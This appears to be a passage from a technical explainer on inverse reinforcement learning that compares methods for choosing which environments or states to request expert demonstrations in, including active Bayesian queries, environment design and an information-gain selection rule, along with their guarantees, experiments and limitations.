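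The same paper qualifies the negative result for a single expert. If the new dynamics are close to the old ones, as measured by the largest principal angle, the loss is small but not zero. Part of the loss depends only on the angle, so more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

In one set of experiments, two experts each crossed a grid with wind from a different direction, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to a grid with wind from a third direction and to one where the actions had switched meanings.

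### Asking about particular states

In the methods described so far, the learner does not choose which demonstrations it receives. Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed an active form of Bayesian IRL in 2009. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and queries the expert in the state where the expert's action is most uncertain under that distribution. In the town with two roads, one trip in ten begins on the side street, so a learner needs 29 random demonstrations for a 95% chance of observing that state, but only one query if it can choose the state directly. According to Villin and colleagues, Bajgar and colleagues proved in 2025 that Bayesian queries of this kind can have a high-probability guarantee.

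State queries reveal the expert's policy sooner, but they can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. However often the learner asks the robot what it would do in the hall of the original building, the robot will answer "left" 71% of the time. To tell those rewards apart, the learner has to query the robot in another building.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner able to observe behaviour in any environment it chooses can identify a reward over d states to accuracy ε from on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, that logarithm is about 12. If only certain environments are available, the paper's greedy method picks the one that most reduces the volume of rewards still possible, and the resulting set of environments is nearly optimal by that measure. Reducing the volume does not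 necessarily improve performance, however, because some of the rewards ruled out may never have led to bad policies.

### Environments where the current guess does worst

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose environments by how much the learner's uncertainty about the reward could reduce its performance there. Given a distribution over rewards, they find the policy with the smallest average loss in each environment, where the loss is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for each possible reward. They then ask for a demonstration in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest.

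Suppose the learner gives the kitchen reward and the button reward equal probability. In the original building, pressing left is best under both, so the average loss is 0. After the swap, every policy that does well under one reward does badly under the other, and the smallest average loss is 2.37. In the locked building, the loss is 0 because pressing left is best under the button reward and loses nothing under the kitchen reward. The rule therefore picks the swapped building. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it a strength that the rule avoids tasks the expert cannot solve.

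One experiment used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. The learner received two demonstrations in each of three mazes. In the run shown, it found all three goals and most of the lava. When all three rounds used the same maze, it found only the goal nearest the start, because the expert never had a reason to go to the others. The learner also didn't find all the goals when the mazes were random.

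For larger problems, the method extends adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns a reward for each state and a separate shaping term. The extension shares the reward across environments but gives each environment its own shaping term. It uses the separate estimates from each environment visited so far instead of a full distribution over rewards.

In the continuous tests, each learner received 50 demonstrations. The selection methods could choose from 20 environments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues then used the learned reward to train new policies in ten others. The scores below are scaled from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the expert.

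| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment design | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random choice of environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, choosing environments at random did at least as well as choosing them deliberately, so most of the improvement comes from having several environments. Deliberate selection did better in the maze and on Swimmer, but by only 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors. On Swimmer, cloning the expert's policy beat every method that learned a reward, because that policy happened to work under all the altered dynamics.

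The maze results also show most clearly how the number of demonstrations affects performance. More demonstrations in a single environment hardly helped, but with environment design, performance on the 20 available environments rose to about 65% of the expert's after 25 demonstrations and then levelled off.

Selection requires solving many planning problems. Their number grows with the number of candidate environments times the square of the number of selections, so five selections from 20 environments require on the order of 500. The method also has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

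### Measuring what each environment can still teach

Villin and colleagues developed a selection method with such a guarantee. In each round, their learner chooses an environment from a finite list, receives one or more demonstrations there and updates its reward weights. To update them, it first removes from each round's data any variation along directions about which that round's environment gives no information, because sampling noise could otherwise push the weights along those directions. It then minimises the regularised IRL loss summed over all rounds.

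The information in an environment is the curvature of its loss, which is high in directions where a small change in the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour. Villin and colleagues add up the curvature matrices of all rounds so far to get the accumulated information G, and compare it with the information M that one more round in a given environment would add. The information gain of that environment is the largest eigenvalue of

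G^(−1/2) · M · G^(−1/2).

An environment's information gain is large when the environment is informative about something the learner has seen little evidence on. After the warm-up described below, the loss from using the current reward in an environment is at most on the order of that environment's information gain times a common error term. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the highest gain, and the active rule picks that environment next.

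Suppose a robot makes one choice in the hall per demonstration, and the learner has to estimate only two weights, one for the kitchen and one for the left button. A demonstration in the original building gives information about the sum of the weights, and one in the swapped building gives information about their difference. After ten demonstrations in the original building and one in the swapped building, the gain is 0.1 for the original and 1 for the swapped, so the learner selects the swapped building next. Another demonstration there halves its gain to 0.5.

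The benefit is greatest when the list contains many near-duplicates. Suppose 99 of 100 buildings are copies of the original and one has its doors swapped. A learner that takes each building in turn sees the swapped one once in 100 demonstrations, so the gain for that building stays at 1. The active rule splits the demonstrations about equally between the two kinds of building and lowers both gains to about 0.02.

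### The warm-up and the guarantee

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so a poor early estimate could make the wrong environment look informative. To prevent this, the method starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments until it has enough information in every direction identifiable from at least one of them. After that, curvatures computed from the estimated weights are within a constant factor of the true ones.

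After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over all the listed environments is of order

d*·d_U/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors, provided that the warm-up took no more than half of the rounds. Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the environments can identify between them, and d* is an effective dimension like the one in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast-rate bound. The number of environments does not appear. For a learner that takes turns throughout, Villin and colleagues' analysis gives the same expression with the number of environments in place of d_U, which is worse whenever there are more environments than directions.

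Like the other fast rates, this one applies to regularised return. The learner can also ask for several demonstrations per round without weakening the guarantee, which is useful if rearranging the environment takes effort. The limit on the number per round, m, is at least d_U·H², which is 10,000 per identifiable direction for 100-step episodes.

The warm-up can grow in proportion to the number of environments, so the guarantee still depends on that number. The warm-up is also far too long to be practical. With the settings of the paper's own experiments, it ends only when the information in the weakest direction exceeds about 3 × 10¹³, and one round can add at most 200,000. The guarantee would therefore begin after more than 100 million rounds. The experiments ran for 100 rounds and used a third of them as warm-up, so their results are little evidence for or against the theorem, which does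 not explain them.

### What the selection saved

Villin and colleagues first built sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and used principal angles to control how much the environments in a set differed. Every method received up to 100 demonstrations, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Selecting among environments made no difference when they all gave the same information about the reward, but when they differed, learners confined to one environment stopped improving.

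The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets, some environments were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
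| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, the active rule chose the environments about equally often, so it had little advantage over taking turns. In the uneven sets, it mostly chose a few representative environments and the most unusual one. In both columns, cloning transferred better than IRL from a single environment. A learned reward therefore had no advantage in new environments until the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

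The largest saving came in a set of 100 mazes with 49 cells and three goals. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100, which is the fivefold reduction the paper reports. The version with a warm-up, the one the theorem covers, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The active rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are informative because a soft-optimal expert that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, and the learner can infer that none of the cells the expert can reach is better than another. Similarly, in the locked building, pressing left 50% of the time indicates the kitchen reward, while pressing left 71% of the time indicates the button reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information, and their rule avoids them. A real person in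 an unsolvable maze might give up or search for a way out instead of wandering at random, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion.

The warm-up reduced performance in every maze test. On the uneven sets of ten environments, using a third of the rounds for warm-up raised the final loss by about 15%, and taking turns for all 100 rounds roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it starts with unexplored directions anyway, but they have not proved this.

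Choosing all the environments in advance, before seeing any demonstrations, worked fairly well on the smaller random problems. In the mazes it did worse than alternating between choosing an environment and seeing a demonstration, so there the learner needed to see how the expert behaved before it could choose well.

The selection rule adds little computation because it reuses policies the learner has already computed to update its reward. Environment design with 100 mazes, by contrast, requires solving on the order of 5,000 extra planning problems in the 50th round alone. Active IRL still has to plan in every environment after each update, which is manageable for 49 cells but could be slow for a robot. Villin and colleagues tested only small problems with finitely many states.

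### Where the guarantee stops

The 1/n rate applies only to environments on the list. For any other environment, the bound includes an extra term for reward directions that affect behaviour there but that no listed environment can identify. For example, if every building on the list forces the robot to alternate between hall and rooms, the learner cannot determine whether the robot's reward favours staying in the kitchen. Reducing this bias requires a more varied list, because better selection from the existing list has no effect on it.

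The learner must also know the relevant features and the expert's temperature, meaning how random its choices are. An error in the temperature has the same effect as rescaling the reward. Villin and colleagues show that this error adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error, so misjudging the temperature by 30% can add nine times as much loss as misjudging it by 10%. More demonstrations do not remove this loss. The theory does not cover fully deterministic experts, and approximating them with a very low temperature makes the constants larger.

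All of these methods assume that the expert is equally competent in every environment. If the doors have just been swapped, the expert may press the old button a few times out of habit, and a learner that assumes those presses are deliberate will infer that the expert likes the button.
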